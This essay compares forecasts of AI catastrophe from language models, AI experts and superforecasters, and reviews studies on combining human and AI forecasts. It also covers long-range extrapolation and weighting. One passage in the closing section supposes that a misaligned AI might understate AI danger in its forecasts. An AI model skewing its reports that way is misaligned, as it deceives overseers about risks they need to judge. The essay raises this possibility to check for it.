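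Actual AI forecasts of catastrophe resemble human forecasts closely enough to suggest that the models may be repeating them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that publishes the equally weighted median of four language models' forecasts. The table compares the probabilities the models give for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity with those from the human groups, who answered slightly differently worded questions.

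| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI models' forecasts are close to those of the 2022 experts at every date. The models may have produced similar forecasts independently, or they may be repeating widely published numbers. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone, so the agreement is a poor reason to count the 12% estimate twice.

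The four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, should not count as four independent forecasters either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three equally accurate models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

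That figure overstates how often the models make the same mistakes. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two people who rightly give a coin toss 50% will have identical errors. Some of the correlation therefore comes from chance in the outcomes, which affects all forecasters. The models also had no access to news. Still, all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If newer models still have some of this bias, their forecasts of disasters may be too high.

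### Do people and AI forecast better together?

The evidence on combining human and AI forecasts comes from questions that resolve within months. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined an AI system's forecasts with prediction-market prices, which stand in for a human crowd. It estimated the weights that gave the best Brier score and tested the combined forecast on questions left out of the estimate.

| Questions | AI alone | Market price alone | Pool | Weight on AI |
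|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |

The combined forecast was more accurate than either of its components on the heavily traded markets, but slightly less accurate than the AI system alone on ForecastBench. The AI system should have received a third of the weight on one set of questions and nearly all of it on the other, so neither weight can safely be used for questions about AI risk.

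Mixing also failed to help when the humans were much weaker. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), language models and 346 managers predicted which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the true one, while the human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Neither groups of models nor human–AI teams beat the best model. But an organiser could not have known in advance which model that would be, and with 30 projects its lead over the other good models could be luck, so it would be fairer to compare the pool with a typical good model.

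Prediction markets can also combine human and AI forecasts. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers and AI agents traded on whether scientific findings would replicate. Mixed markets did as well as or better than markets of agents alone. Only three of the six subjects also had human-only markets, with five findings each, so the comparison of all three kinds of market rests on 15 outcomes.

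Letting people consult AI before they answer has had mixed results. In Schoenegger, Park and colleagues' *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), AI assistants made 991 people's forecasts more accurate. One of the two assistants helped even though it had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates, so people must have gained something besides good numbers to copy, perhaps a reason to think longer.

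Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with 77 people and 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, and the AI models alone averaged 0.055. Ming sorted the 42 people who used AI by how they worked with it:

- The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104.
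- Nine used it to check a guess they had already made. They scored 0.317, which is worse than always saying 50%.
- Nine reasoned back and forth with it and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

Overall, the 42 averaged about 0.136, so most of the AI's advantage disappeared when people chose the final number. The groups are small and Ming defined them after the fact, so the nine successes are weak evidence that training people to work this way would help.

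*Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, notes that such teams have, on average, done worse than the better of the two alone. The paper considers this finding too pessimistic because it underrates how people learn. That is encouraging for forecasting questions that resolve every month, but it offers little for forecasting extinction, where people never find out whether they were right to overrule the AI.

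If people see the AI forecast before making their own, an organiser who averages the human and AI forecasts counts the AI twice. Collecting the human forecasts first avoids this and builds the separate track records needed to set weights.

An organiser might instead ask a language model to read everyone's arguments and decide. The AIA Forecaster paper tested this with ten forecasts from the same system on each question. A plain average scored 0.1140, where lower is better. A model did worse when it picked the best of the ten (0.1191) or reasoned its way to a new number (0.1168). The only method that beat the average, and only slightly (0.1125), used a model that searched for facts to settle the disagreements and replaced the average only when it was highly confident. Looking up facts can seldom settle a dispute about extinction in 2100.

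### AI forecasts of distant and conditional events

More capable models are not always better at long-range forecasting. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had roughly 30 language models forecast ranges of future values in a strategy game, simulated epidemics and historical data. They scored the whole range and compared the scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks.

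In the game, more capable models gave better forecasts at the shortest horizon (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) and worse ones at the longest (−0.42). In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then crashed, the correlation was −0.62, but it was 0.61 when growth was linear before the same kind of crash. The stronger models identified the exponential growth and extrapolated it further, so their upper estimates were far too high when it stopped. The same pattern appeared in American measles records, house prices and hyperinflation.

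Subject knowledge did not reliably improve forecasts. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian inflation, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend. Its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

This matters for AI risk because AI progress is also a fast-growing series whose growth may or may not continue. AIRO chooses its four models by their rank on the same Epoch index and has no test of their long-range accuracy. But its questions are yes-or-no questions, and the more capable models did better on such questions in the game. AIRO's models are also newer than the ones Merrill and colleagues tested. Their study is a reason for caution about AIRO's choice of models, but it doesn't show that AIRO's numbers are too high.

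AI systems are also weak on conditional questions. They did significantly worse on them in the institute's late-2025 test, and the experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 still placed them behind top superforecasters. AIRO publishes conditional forecasts anyway. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

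Alexander also explains why a conditional forecast may not show what a government should do. A bad economy can cause an election result as well as follow from it. Similarly, a forecaster might say that catastrophe is more likely if governments restrict AI, because governments would mostly restrict it after alarming incidents. That forecast would not mean that restrictions are dangerous.

Agreement among forecasters doesn't show that they are right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two commercial AI systems how likely Americans were to have half as many colds by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. All three may be right or may share the same plausible mistake, and we won't know which until 2040.

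### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

In 2022, AI experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but by spring 2026 they no longer did. LEAP participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The first two rows of the table show the average ratings of people who answered in both years.

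| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact by 2040, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median year for artificial general intelligence | 2050 | 2047 | – |

The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100, and the years in the table are conditional on this happening.

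Superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did and now expect both milestones slightly sooner than experts do. They also gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, while experts gave 62%. For forecasts of the speed of AI progress, the choice between the two groups now matters much less than it did in 2022.

Human and AI forecasters may both still underestimate the speed of AI progress. In late 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, which Alexander counts among the forecasts that turned out too low.

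Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. When all forecasters err in the same direction, no set of weights between 0 and 1 can remove the error, because a weighted average always falls within the range of the individual forecasts. An organiser would have to shift the combined forecast, but a forecast corrected for past underestimates could overshoot if progress slows, as the stronger models' forecasts did with epidemics.

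### Whom to lean on

AI experts have the better record on AI milestones from the 2022 tournament, and they know the technology. Their critics reply that people worried about AI are more likely to enter the field. The 2026 LEAP survey, whose panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, gives this some support. Its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, compared with 12% for the AI experts of 2022. The two groups answered four years apart, so their makeup may not be the only reason for the difference.

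*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) raises a different problem. *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known set of predictions from 2021, was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. Nardo, who writes as a member of the same community, thinks that politics and the economy will increasingly decide how AI goes. If so, the experts' record on technology covers a shrinking part of what they need to forecast. Some experts also work for companies that sell AI, which may give them reasons to exaggerate its power or understate its dangers.

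Superforecasters weren't chosen for their views on AI, and their skill is better documented than anyone else's. They have also been willing to change their minds. But they showed that skill on events a few months away, and they did worse than the experts on the 2022 milestones. Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, recommends combining superforecasters with AI, but studies of mixed forecasts only sometimes support this.

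AI forecasters matched the best people on short-run questions in 2026, and they can answer hundreds of risk questions every day. But they have possible conflicts of interest when the subject is AI. OpenAI and Anthropic train all of AIRO's models and have a commercial stake in how dangerous AI appears. A misaligned system might also have a reason to understate the danger, so a low forecast from an AI system is weaker evidence of safety than the same forecast from a person. Nothing suggests that AIRO's models are understating the danger, and AIRO's forecasts are higher than those of the 2026 experts. An organiser could partly check for understatement with short-run questions, for example by testing whether each company's models underestimate the chance of incidents involving that company.

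The case for equal weights is that nobody can be very sure which group is right about extinction, and an organiser with only a weak opinion should stay close to them. Equal weights also prevent the most persuasive group from gaining a larger share. However, whoever chooses which members to include then controls the result. If AIRO's four models joined the two human groups as separate members, AI would hold two thirds of the weight. Equal weights also ignore the available evidence, such as the experts' better record on AI milestones.

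How much the weights matter depends on the decision. Hadshar and the institute also asked the 2022 participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different extinction risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, so AI would have come first under any weighting of the two groups. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first when asked to divide $50 billion from scratch, and there the weights would have mattered.
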